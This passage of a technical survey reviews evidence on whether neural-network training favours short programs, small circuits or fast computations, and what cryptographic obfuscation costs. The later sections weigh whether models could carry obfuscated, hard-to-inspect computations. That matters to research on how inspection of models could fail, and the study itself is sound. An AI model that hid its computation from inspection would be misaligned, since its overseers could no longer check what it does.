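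Direct tests have disagreed too. Peleg and Hein (2024) ran guess-and-check with up to 32 examples and found networks that performed worse than those from gradient descent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used larger datasets and a method from molecular dynamics, and in many cases typical random solutions did as well as trained ones, or better. Pakman and colleagues used datasets of intermediate size and image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Their algorithm takes a random walk through weight space and steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. The amount of steering it needs shows how many weight settings have each level of accuracy.

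The results for the simplest of their three designs, on pictures of handwritten digits, were:

| Training images | Accuracy of typical random solution | Accuracy after gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also narrowed in most other cases, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as data grow. Measured by the ratio of errors, however, the advantage grows on digits. The random solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 digits, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On pictures of clothing, the ratio falls from about 1.7 to 1.4. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable first approximation to training in these small networks, but it leaves a sizeable difference unexplained.

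### Boolean functions of seven bits

Most measurements of P(f) use functions that take seven bits and return one. Such a function has 128 possible inputs, so its truth table is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis began this line of work in 2018. They drew random weights for small networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. They found that P(f) obeyed a bound of the form

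P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

where a and b are constants. K̃(f) is a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which gives a low score to a truth table with many repeated patterns. The bound limits P(f) only from above. A function with a high score must be rare, but a function with a low score may be rare as well.

They also found that the Lempel-Ziv score correlated with estimates of Boolean complexity, the size of the smallest logical expression for the function. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), Mingard and colleagues gave one reason why simple functions come up so often. They proved that random weights in a single unit without a threshold favour functions with low entropy, which return mostly 0s or mostly 1s. Such a function always has a short expression. If it returns 1 on only three inputs, listing those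 inputs takes at most 3 × 7 = 21 entries.

Mingard and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that earlier researchers could not change the bias of a ReLU network very much, so they could not show that this bias, and not some other property, made the network generalise well. The 2025 experiments instead used tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. Similar inputs remain similar as they pass through the layers when the random weights are small, but large weights put the network in a chaotic regime, where each layer amplifies small differences. Changing σ, the spread of the random weights, therefore changes the bias. Mingard and colleagues varied σ from 1 to 8 in a ten-layer network, drawing 100 million sets of weights.

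At σ = 1, P(f) falls roughly like 2^(−K), where K is the Lempel-Ziv score. The number of functions with score K grows roughly like 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. If P(f) fell slightly more slowly, like 2^(−0.9K), the total probability of each level would double with every ten bits, and functions with a score of 100 would together be about 1,000 times likelier than those with a score near zero. At σ = 8, each of the simplest functions is still about 10^25 times likelier than the average function, but there are so many complex functions that the network nearly always produces one of them.

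Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. On simple targets, the σ = 1 network made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 network, which usually learned a function more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both did badly. They also tried rejecting all functions above a set complexity. Raising that limit above the target's complexity made little difference to the σ = 1 network, because it rarely learned complex functions.

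They also used the prior to predict what training would find. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs gets m random training examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m. For an error of 10% and 64 examples, that is about 1 in 850. Multiplying this by the prior gives

P(K after training) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m

where P(K) is the total prior probability of all functions with score K, and ε(K) is the error of the most accurate of them. In practice, they averaged the second factor over the five best functions at each score. The formula matched the main trends in 1,000 training runs for each case, at both values of σ and for targets of different complexity. This is good evidence that the prior shapes how complex the learned function is. It is weaker evidence about which particular function training selects, because the comparison groups all functions with the same score.

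Networks trained on images behaved similarly. Raising σ or adding layers lowered accuracy on handwritten digits and small photographs. In the digit experiments, raising σ also made complex functions more likely under random weights. These experiments measured complexity by how densely the network's decision boundaries are packed around the images, because the networks have far too many inputs for a truth table.

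### Networks that favour complex functions

Only some network designs are biased toward simple functions. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment of Valle-Pérez and colleagues with 10,000 random networks per setting and confirmed the bias for ReLU. In another setting, the functions were odd, meaning that reversing every input also reverses the output, but had no other regularity. All 2^64 odd functions of seven bits were equally likely. Yang and Salman traced this to the limit of very wide layers, in which a random network of this kind contains every odd frequency in equal strength.

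In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) studied more network designs and more measures of simplicity, again without training. They found that common designs favour low frequencies, meaning outputs that change slowly as the input changes. Each design has a characteristic level of complexity, which is often low but need not be.

This level does not suit every task. Teney and Jiang (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to search for the activation function (the rule that each unit applies to its input) that worked best on a given task. On images, the search found one nearly identical to ReLU. It found activation functions that favour more complex functions and perform better on tables of data, regression, some small algorithmic tasks and datasets with misleading shortcuts, all areas where neural networks have historically struggled.

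Low frequency also differs from all three measures of simplicity in this debate. Parity changes its output whenever a single input bit changes, so it has the highest possible frequency. But it has a very short program, and 24 gates are enough to compute it for seven bits. A prior favouring low frequency would therefore count against parity, even though priors favouring short programs, short running times or small circuits would all favour it.

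### Telling the three priors apart

Seven-bit functions are too small to show whether P(f) follows program length, running time or circuit size. A circuit can use the first four bits to choose among 16 functions of the other three. Choosing takes 15 selectors of three gates each, and each of the 16 functions takes at most five gates, so 125 gates are enough for any seven-bit function. So no seven-bit function can have a short description but need an enormous circuit. Program length is also hardly meaningful at this scale, because a different choice of universal computer could change it by more than 128 bits, the length of the function's entire truth table.

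The Lempel-Ziv score measures complexity by detecting repeated patterns. If a short program produces a string through a long scrambling computation, the score finds few patterns in the string and is high, even though the program is short. Program length and circuit size differ most on such strings, and circuit size is high for them too. A close fit between P(f) and the Lempel-Ziv score is therefore no evidence for program length over circuit size.

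A better test would use a function that is short to describe but needs a large circuit. Suppose the function takes a 16-bit input and applies a 400-gate scrambling step 1,000 times. The program is about 1,000 bits long, while the truth table has 65,536 bits. If the computation has no shortcut, the smallest circuit is about as large as for a randomly chosen function, which needs thousands of gates. A description-length prior would make the scrambled function about 2^64,000 times likelier than a typical random one, while a circuit-size prior would give the two almost equal probability. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior would also strongly favor the scrambled function, because its 400,000 operations add only about 19 bits to the program's 1,000.

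An experimenter could make this comparison in both a looped network and an ordinary one. The minimum-norm theorems suggest that only the looped network should favour the scrambled function. Plain sampling could not test this, because 100 million draws reveal only functions with a probability above roughly 2^(−27). Researchers would have to estimate much smaller volumes indirectly, as Pakman and colleagues did. The seven-bit experiments do not include such a test.

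P(f) also doesn't show how likely random weights are to implement an obfuscated program rather than a plain one, because both compute the same function and P(f) counts their weight settings together. The number of possible obfuscated versions increases the obfuscated share of that total. If an obfuscator uses k random bits, there may be 2^k different obfuscated versions of the same program. Each version may be very unlikely, but together they are up to 2^k times as likely as any one of them. Arguments about the smallest weights don't account for this, because they cover only one solution.

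### Treating weights as programs

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, approached the same question theoretically, starting with programs and then replacing them with weights.

A uniform prior over strings of exactly T bits gives each string a weight of 2^(−T). If a program needs only C bits, the computer never reads the other T − C, which can take any values. So 2^(T − C) of the strings run this program, a share of 2^(−C). The uniform prior therefore favours short programs exponentially, without anyone building in that preference.

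Next, consider a Bayesian learner that predicts a series of yes-or-no labels by averaging over all these programs, each of which outputs a probability. If the learner gives probability q to the correct label, its error is −log₂ q bits. After each label, it shifts weight toward the programs that predicted it well. Its total error is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the programs gave to the whole series. This average is at least the contribution of any one program μ\*, which has a share of 2^(−C(μ\*)), so

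total error of the learner ≤ C(μ\*) + total error of μ\*

The learner therefore does nearly as well as the best program, with a one-time penalty equal to that program's length. Bushnaq then limits the computer to t steps and s cells of memory. The proof still holds for every program that stays within these limits. Switching computers adds the length of a simulator to the bound and multiplies the time needed by roughly log t.

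The time limit only excludes programs that need more than t steps. Two equally long programs have the same weight even if one finishes at once and the other needs all t steps. Bounded induction of this kind uses a description-length prior restricted to programs that are fast enough, so it would not penalize an obfuscated program for being slow unless the program exceeded the limit.

For a network with D weights, Bushnaq draws each weight uniformly from a fixed interval. He picks a reference setting w\* and a tolerance ε, and asks what share of all weight settings gives nearly the same answers as w\*. The logarithms of their probabilities must differ by at most ε on every possible input. If C(w\*, ε) is the negative logarithm of that share, then over N labels

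total error of the learner ≤ C(w\*, ε) + Nε + total error of w\*

For example, if the share is 2^(−500), ε is 0.001 and there are 100,000 labels, the learner's total error exceeds that of w\* by at most 600 bits, or 0.006 bits per label. The definition requires agreement on every input so that the bound still applies when the inputs come from different sources, such as when a classifier learns from animals photographed outdoors and then sees animals indoors.

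This proof concerns volumes of weight space and holds for any parameterized family of functions, including polynomials. Extending it to programs would require showing that every short program occupies a large enough volume. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since many cannot simulate a general computer. It might hold for recurrent networks or for transformers with chain of thought, but he has not managed to prove it, because it is hard to keep weights the program does not use from disturbing the computation, whatever their values. His constructions so far need more than one bit's worth of volume for each bit of program.

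For ordinary feedforward networks, the closest proof is by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), as described by Ebtekar and colleagues. It shows that in a wide network, functions that a much narrower network could also compute occupy a disproportionately large region of weight space. This result fits a circuit-size prior more naturally than a description-length prior, because a small network can directly encode a small circuit. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs.

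### Degenerate weights and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, the "SLT" of Bushnaq's title, studies a similar volume. Let V(ε) be the share of weight settings whose average error on the training distribution is within ε of the best possible. For small ε,

−log₂ V(ε) ≈ λ · log₂(1/ε)

where λ is the learning coefficient. Each time the tolerance halves, describing a good enough setting takes λ more bits. A single weight shows what this means. If the error grows with the square of the weight's distance from its best value, λ is 1/2. If it grows with the fourth power, λ is 1/4, and if the weight has no effect, λ is 0. Weights that can move with little or no effect are called degenerate.

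Without degenerate weights, λ would be half the number of weights for every function, and V(ε) would shrink at the same rate for all of them. Any preference at this level therefore comes from degeneracy. In singular learning theory, ε is proportional to 1/N, so specifying a solution takes about λ log₂ N bits. This number grows with the amount of data, while the length of a program stays fixed, which makes it a problem to read λ as program length. With enough data, a function with a low λ is preferred to one with a high λ, even if its program is longer.

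A short program can still put an upper limit on λ, because the bits it leaves unused can correspond to degenerate weights. The connection is one-sided, since a longer implementation can have an even lower λ if it corrects small errors, which makes small changes to its weights less harmful. A large volume can therefore reflect robustness as well as brevity, and an obfuscated program could in principle be robust too. The argument also treats weights as continuous, but real weights have finite precision, so V(ε) stops shrinking once ε is too small for that precision to resolve.

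Researchers also disagree about how much the theory predicts. Its main theorems assume unlimited data drawn independently from one distribution, although Bushnaq reports that they hold fairly well for finite data. Pakman and colleagues make the deeper objection that it is either circular or ill-defined to say that networks generalise because good solutions occupy a large volume, since whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data. They consider simplicity the more basic explanation and volume a consequence of it. Once the learning coefficient λ is known, the theory predicts how a Bayesian learner's error falls, but finding out which functions have a low λ requires a separate analysis of each network design.

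In the theory's favour, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that degeneracy strongly affects the late stages of real training. They model gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. In this model, with reasonable training settings, the probability of reaching each nearby set of weights is almost the Bayesian posterior, except that the data are weighted differently and there is a correction for regions that are hard to reach. They report experimental support from several models and datasets. The result is local, so it does not explain which part of weight space training reaches.

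### Random weights in looped networks

Random weights seem most likely to favour short programs in looped networks, because the minimum weight norm of these networks tracks program length. Musat examines this case in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* and gets a partly negative result. He draws every weight independently from the same distribution and lets the network grow without limit. The outcome depends on the expected number of non-zero weights.

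If this number stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything, because a few non-zero weights scattered over a huge network almost never form a path to an output. If the number grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm approaches zero, so the networks his theorem describes practically never appear. The description-length prior doesn't follow from the theorem about smallest weights in either case.

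This does not refute Bushnaq's conjecture. When weights are uniformly random, nearly all of them are non-zero, so Bushnaq's setting falls under Musat's second case. Musat leaves open whether the large-norm networks in that case might still favour short programs, since a network can have many non-zero weights that do not affect its output. He also has not studied networks whose size is random as well as their weights.

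### The case for a universal prior

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that general-purpose learning requires a prior over all programs, whether or not random weights supply one. Any narrower prior, they say, assumes some structure in the data, and past success cannot justify that assumption. They apply their counting argument to a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes a fixed function and survives a day only if it answers that day's input correctly. In this model, selection improves predictions only if the initial population already favours some functions over others.

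*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that Solomonoff's prior, the natural choice of description-length prior, depends on the choice of universal computer. Ebtekar and colleagues answer this by giving the computer access to all the information the learner already has, including other programming languages. A program is then short if it is easy to specify given that information. They prove that a rival predictor's advantage over this prior is at most, up to a constant, the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the learner lacked. A rival that stored the test answers would outperform the prior, but no short program can create such information from nothing.

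The theorem guarantees only that no realistic rival predicts much better, so the predictions can still be inaccurate. It is compatible with Teney and Jiang's finding that some tasks need a more complex bias, since the learner's starting information can include knowledge about the task. But it assumes unlimited computing time, so it gives no reason to prefer fast programs to slow ones. Ebtekar and colleagues set aside the trade-off between computing time and the amount of data needed.

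Ebtekar and colleagues see some evidence that real networks approximate such a prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained a network entirely on the output of random programs, and it learned to predict sequences somewhat as Solomonoff's method would. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, by the same counting argument, the training data cannot fully explain this success, so the network must have had a helpful bias before training began. But Grau-Moya and colleagues ran their random programs under a time limit, so the experiment cannot show whether that bias would extend to short programs that take very long to run.

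## Measurements of how much computation trained networks use

Trained networks give more direct evidence about what training favours than proofs or networks with random weights do. But an ordinary network takes the same time and hardware to run whatever its weights are, and even a layer that changes nothing has to run. A preference for fast or small solutions can therefore show up only in how much of the network affects its output.

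If a trained network leaves half its layers idle, the cause must be something that training responds to, such as the weight norm or the way gradients pass through the layers. It can't be that idle layers run faster, because training doesn't respond to speed.

### Depth in image classifiers

In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) trained image classifiers with different numbers of layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After each layer, they averaged the network's internal representations of the training images in each class, then assigned every image to the class with the nearest average. They defined the effective depth as the first layer at which this rule classifies nearly every training image correctly, meaning that the network has already separated the classes there.

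In networks with eight or more hidden layers, the rule classified almost 100% of training images correctly from the eighth layer onward, so the paper describes these networks as effectively seven layers deep. Adding more layers did not change this effective depth much. The paper concludes that gradient descent with weight decay finds solutions of roughly the same small depth however many layers are available, though not necessarily the smallest depth possible.

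Effective depth rose when some labels were replaced with random ones, which a network can only memorise. On handwritten digits, with an error tolerance of 1%, it went from 5 to 10 when 2% of the labels were random. A lookup table can be a very shallow circuit, but only if it is wide. Every layer in these networks had the same fixed width, so memorising more examples took more layers, and effective depth here partly measures circuit size.

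Earlier work on residual networks gives one reason training might favour shallow solutions. A signal in a residual network can pass through each block of layers or skip it, so a network with 54 blocks has 2^54 routes from input to output, which pass through 27 blocks on average. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) measured how much gradient reaches the input along routes of different lengths in a 110-layer network of this kind. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through, so most of it came from routes only 10 to 34 layers long.

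They also deleted blocks from the trained residual network. Removing one of its 54 blocks usually made no noticeable difference, while removing any single layer from a 15-layer network without shortcuts reduced its accuracy to chance. With ten blocks removed, the residual network still classified about 80% of images correctly.

The gradient measurement concerns which solutions gradient descent can find. Long chains of computation receive a weak training signal, so training may miss a deep solution even if nothing penalizes depth. The deletions show that the blocks do not depend much on one another, but not that a dispensable block does nothing, since other blocks may do similar work.

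The task may not need much depth either. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) compared networks with about 1.7 million weights each. One with 14 layers and ten parallel functions in each block misclassified 6.42% of CIFAR-10 images, against 6.37% for the better of two 110-layer networks. With eight layers, the error was 7.37%. *On residual network depth* (2025) cites a similar finding that wide residual networks outperformed much deeper, thinner ones and took less computation to train. If 14 sequential steps are enough for a task, the fact that a 110-layer network uses only a few of its layers is weak evidence of what training would produce on a task that needs a hundred steps.

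### Depth in language models

Language models are a better test, because some of the problems they solve have many steps. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on school mathematics problems. They ran the model on a problem, ran it again with one layer skipped, and recorded how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed these contributions a lot, and much more than skipping one in the second half.

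Skipping a layer in the second half of the network still affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did, but it barely affected the computation for later tokens. Csordás and colleagues also decoded the model's intermediate states into words, and from about the middle of the network the decoded words increasingly matched the final output. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and doesn't produce intermediate results for later use.

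Harder problems did not use more depth, measured as the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. With 20 random examples per level, this score did not rise with the difficulty of competition problems or with the number of reasoning steps in a question.

Part of the drop in the second half may come from the network's design. Each layer adds its output to a running total that grows with depth, so a late layer needs larger weights to have the same influence as an early one, and weight decay discourages large weights. Csordás and colleagues found that the large pretrained language models they tested used a fixed depth, but that smaller models trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation. This effect was stronger in a design that shares weights between layers.

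Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar methods to the Qwen 2.5 models. They defined effective depth in three ways:

- the layer where the network switches from mostly erasing information in the running total to strengthening it;
- the layer where the gap between the decoded guess and the final output falls below half its maximum;
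- the layer where the five likeliest tokens in the two first overlap by more than 30%.

On a test of everyday sentence completion, the effective depths of the base models, as shares of all layers, were:

| Model | Layers | Switch to strengthening | Gap halved | Likeliest tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 75% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 61% | 86% | 89% |
| 14B | 48 | 58% | 85% | 96% |
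| 32B | 64 | 69% | 95% | 97% |

The measures give different estimates of how much of the network is in use. For the largest model, the unused part is about a third of the layers or almost none, depending on the measure. The measures can also be unstable. For one 1.5B model, the second measure gave 7% on school mathematics, but 75% and 89% on the other two tests. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability.

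The share of layers a model uses is evidence about the minimal-depth hypothesis. Galanti and colleagues found that deeper image classifiers used about the same number of layers as shallower ones. In the language models, the share stayed roughly constant, so deeper models used more layers. By the first measure, the 28-layer models used 17 layers, the 48-layer model used 28 and the 64-layer model used 44. A strong preference for few layers should have limited this increase, unless the larger models needed the extra layers to predict better.

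Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the internal states of a 14B model from those of a 1.5B model, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. This is some evidence that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. Training therefore doesn't seem to minimize the number of layers that language models use, even when it could.

The location of the spare layers also varies. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped layers in LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The layers it could do without were mostly in the first 40–60% of the network. It kept 94% of its original accuracy on school mathematics when eight carefully chosen, non-adjacent layers were skipped, but only 40% when the choice could include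 adjacent layers. So a model may be able to lose any one of several layers but not all of them at once. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also found uneven use of depth in 26 variants of protein models, so the pattern is not limited to human language.

### Weight norm and the switch from memorising to generalising

Grokking, the delayed switch from memorising to generalising, shows more directly what training favours. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to competition between two mechanisms inside one network, one that memorises the training examples and one that computes the general rule. The paper calls a mechanism efficient if it produces large output scores with a small weight norm. Larger scores make the network more confident, which lowers its training loss if its answers are right.

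Weight decay pushes the other way, toward smaller weights. Once memorisation and the general rule both get every training example right, the network can lower the sum of its error and the weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient mechanism and weakening the other. The general rule takes longer to develop, so the network memorises first and switches later.

Which mechanism is more efficient depends on the amount of data. The general rule already gives the right answer for a new example, so it needs no extra norm, while a memorising mechanism needs more norm to store the example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for a given level of confidence the rule needs a squared norm of 3,000 and memorising needs 2 per example. Memorising then needs less norm than the rule below 1,500 examples and more above that. The strength of weight decay does not change this crossover, because it scales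 the penalty on both squared norms by the same factor.

Varma and colleagues tested this on small transformers that add two numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible inputs. They trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on enough data that they learned almost nothing but the rule. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach the same scores, but the others did not.

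They also predicted a new effect they call ungrokking. When they continued training networks that had already learned the rule on a small subset of the same data, accuracy on the remaining inputs fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero if the subset was below a certain size. This threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. Near the threshold, some networks settled on a mixture of memorisation and the rule. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling accuracy on the remaining inputs long after they had memorised the training set.

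Ungrokking is stronger evidence than grokking that training favours one solution over another, because the network starts with the rule and training moves it away from it. A network that never learns the rule may have failed to find it.

The explanation is incomplete, because networks can also grok without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favours the same mechanisms in some other way. The norm needed for the same scores varied between runs, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some that had learned the rule. Varma and colleagues suggest that one algorithm can have many implementations with different efficiencies, and that the starting weights determine which one training produces.

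#### Whether "efficient" means short or small

In modular addition, the rule needs a shorter program and a smaller circuit than the memorised answers do. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits to store, so 1,500 unrelated answers take about 10,000 bits and at least several hundred logic gates. A program for the rule needs only a few lines. A circuit for the rule adds two seven-bit numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, which takes one or two hundred gates. Preferences for short programs and for small circuits therefore both predict a crossover.

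A preference for speed would not explain the switch, because the network takes the same time with either mechanism. The theorems about smallest weights suggest that the norm should follow circuit size in these networks, which have no loops, and program length in networks with loops. The grokking experiments are compatible with this but do not test it.

### Model size and double descent

Hubinger's double-descent argument in *Musings on the Speed Prior* is based on the size of the whole network rather than the size of the parts the network uses. He treats the smallest network that fits the data as the fastest one, and error on new data peaks at about that size.

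Hubinger also argues that this explains why very large networks generalise well. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including ones that need more computation, so the limit on computation matters less and simplicity has more influence on which algorithm training selects. On this view, increasing network size shifts the prior away from a speed prior and towards a description-length prior.

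One reply is that these experiments vary width, not depth, so the argument applies only to operation counts. Hubinger adds that networks with very different width-to-depth ratios perform about equally well, so developers could penalize depth quite heavily without losing much performance.

The argument has a weakness even for operation counts, because the size of a network is only an upper limit on the size of the mechanism inside it. A large network can implement a small circuit and leave the rest of its weights close to zero. Gradient descent may also need a much larger network to find a solution than is needed to represent one. The peak in error may occur because gradient descent works badly when a network has no spare weights, rather than because small circuits generalise badly.

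Limiting the number of available weights is also different from favouring small circuits within a large network. If extra weights make it easier for gradient descent to find small circuits, a circuit-size prior predicts that larger networks will generalise better, as Hubinger's account does. His conclusion follows only if better generalisation means the network is closer to a description-length prior in particular.

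### Running time in looped models

The running time of a looped language model can vary. The model may have a halting head, a small extra layer that gives the probability of stopping after each pass through the shared layers.

In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) let each layer of a 12-layer model repeat up to three, five or seven times, without penalizing repeats. The expected number of repeats rose during training, mostly in the later layers, and only after the model had become reasonably good at predicting text. Repeats improved predictions on mathematical text, where the model with up to three repeats needed 1.69 bits to encode each byte, compared with 2.16 for a model without repeats and 1.80 for a 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation.

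However, a model can run more repeats than the expected number suggests. The model of Frey and colleagues runs every repeat and combines the resulting states, weighted by the stopping probabilities. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained models with up to eight passes on a similar mixture. Their halting heads predicted an average of fewer than four passes, but when they stopped each token once its total stopping probability reached 90%, tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 passes.

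Wu and colleagues then trained models in which every pass had to make a usable prediction, and added a penalty that favours early stopping. With a weak penalty, the expected number of passes rose during training to well beyond the three or so that the penalty favoured. Tokens went through more than six passes even under a rule that stopped them once their cumulative stopping probability reached 5%. With a penalty ten times stronger, tokens went through about three passes under a somewhat stricter rule.

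Most of the later passes helped little. Among the smallest models, one trained to run three passes needed only about 0.02 more bits per byte than one trained to run eight. Models trained with a weak penalty still did not learn to skip these passes.

The penalty compares the head's stopping probabilities with a distribution in which each further pass is three quarters as likely as the one before. For a token that always stops at the same pass, one more pass adds log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits, times the strength of the penalty, which comes to 0.004 bits per token at the weak setting and 0.04 at the strong one. If a token is about 4.5 bytes long, the gain from running eight passes instead of three is about 0.09 bits per token, or 0.018 per extra pass. By this rough calculation, the gain from an extra pass exceeds the added penalty at the weak setting but not at the strong one.

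This penalty grows in proportion to the number of passes, so it penalizes long computations much more than Levin's or Schmidhuber's logarithmic penalties do. Without any penalty, even a tiny improvement in prediction justifies another pass.

Wu and colleagues attribute the climb under a weak penalty to their training method, which weights each pass by the probability of stopping there and so improves only the passes at which the head is already likely to stop. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) likewise points out that the halting mechanism determines which passes receive training. The climb therefore does not mean that training favours slow computation for its own sake. Still, neither Frey and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues found that models learned to stop early without strong pressure.

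With a strong penalty, the models also adapted the number of passes to the difficulty of each token, which the ordinary language models in the depth studies did not seem to do. When Wu and colleagues kept the same numbers of passes but assigned them to tokens at random, the 140M model's loss rose from 1.220 to 1.229 bits per byte. The difference is small, but larger than the noise in their measurements.

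### Running time in chain of thought

Models that write out their reasoning can also run for longer without more weights. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen models with versions trained to produce long chains of thought, and found that the reasoning versions did not use more of their layers. By the first of the three measures, the 32B model and its reasoning version both had an effective depth of 73% on competition mathematics. They attribute the better reasoning to longer text rather than deeper computation per token.

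Whether training discourages long text depends on the reward. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so correct solutions get the same reward whatever their length. A developer can penalize length by subtracting a small amount for every token. If the reward for a right answer is 1 and the penalty is 0.0001 per token, writing another 100 tokens increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point.

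Like the penalty on passes, this penalty grows in proportion to running time. A fixed limit on the length of the text, like the time limit in Bushnaq's proof, only excludes solutions that are too slow. Neither the penalty nor the limit affects computation inside the layers, which takes the same time for every token.

### Separating short programs from small circuits

The scrambled function from the previous section, which applies a 400-gate step 1,000 times to a 16-bit input, shows which of these measurements could distinguish the priors. A program of about 1,000 bits computes the function, while memorising its one-bit answers takes about one bit per example. If training favoured short programs, the rule should have the advantage over memorisation after roughly 1,000 examples. If training favoured small circuits, the rule should never have the advantage, because it takes 400,000 gates when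 written out step by step, while a table of all 65,536 answers takes only about 25,000.

An ungrokking experiment could test this without requiring gradient descent to find the rule. Researchers would hand-code the rule into a looped network and an ordinary one, train both on subsets of different sizes, and see at which sizes each network stops using the rule. The ordinary network would need thousands of layers for the full function, so a version with fewer steps would be more practical.

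Depth measurements cannot separate the two priors, because a network that uses few layers might contain a large table, a small circuit or a short program that finishes quickly. Double-descent experiments change the number of available weights without measuring how many the solution needs. Experiments with halting heads separate running time from program length most clearly, since the weights stay the same on every pass. However, they mainly measure the effect of a penalty that the developers chose.

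The weight-norm method could also compare plain and obfuscated implementations of the same function. Researchers could start a network from each and measure how much weight norm it needs to produce the same scores. The difference would show how strongly weight decay favours the plain version, at least for functions small enough to build by hand.

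## Proofs about what obfuscation costs under each measure

Weight decay can favour a plain program over an obfuscated one only if the obfuscated version needs more weights or larger ones. Cryptographers have proved how much larger or slower obfuscation makes a program, mostly for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which is precisely defined. Their results concern programs and circuits, so applying them to networks requires converting gates and stored bits into weights.

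### What indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees

*Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Block, 2026) defines an obfuscator as a randomized algorithm that takes a circuit C and a security parameter λ and returns a new circuit that computes the same function as C. It must run in time polynomial in λ and the size of C. The security parameter sets how hard an attack should be. At λ = 128, for example, the best attack should take about 2^128 steps.

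An obfuscator provides iO if it also satisfies

iO(C₁) ≈ iO(C₂) whenever C₁ and C₂ have the same size and compute the same function

The symbol ≈ means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two outputs apart noticeably better than by guessing. *Constructions for Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) includes the equal-size condition in its definition. Without this condition, the length of the output could reveal which circuit was obfuscated. To hide the difference between a circuit of 1,000 gates and an equivalent one of 5,000, a developer first has to pad the smaller one with 4,000 dummy gates.

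*Indistinguishability obfuscation*, a survey chapter from 2022, describes iO as a kind of pseudo-canonicalization. Canonicalization would turn all circuits that compute the same function into one fixed circuit, while the outputs of iO only have to look as if this had happened. A function's full table of answers is a canonical form, but it has 2^n entries for n input bits. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) notes that the alphabetically first circuit of a given size that computes the function is also a canonical form. So is the smallest circuit, given a rule for breaking ties, but nobody knows an efficient way to find either circuit.

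The guarantee is weaker than virtual black-box security, the ideal in which an obfuscated program reveals nothing except its answers. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* recounts the 2001 proof that no obfuscator can achieve this ideal for every program. The counterexample is, roughly, a program that prints a secret when its input is any program that behaves as it does. Anyone with an obfuscated copy can run it on itself and read the secret, but someone who can only submit inputs and see answers has no such program to submit.

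iO hides only the differences between equivalent circuits. If every circuit of a certain size for a function gives away some fact, the obfuscated version may give it away too. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, cite a proof that efficient iO is equivalent to best-possible obfuscation, which reveals no more than any other program of similar size for the same function would.

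iO also gives no protection to a function that an observer can work out from its answers, and it does not conceal that obfuscation has taken place. Nor does it rule out simplifying the result. An efficient simplifier could exist for some functions, but it would have to return the same kind of circuit whichever of the equivalent originals went in.

### How much larger and slower programs become

The first general obfuscation constructions made programs vastly larger. Muraleedharan and colleagues report that an early line of work turned a logical formula of size s into an obfuscated program of size about s^10.92, which later work reduced to about s^5. Ignoring constant factors, a formula of size 1,000 would grow to about 10^33 with the early constructions and 10^15 with the later ones.

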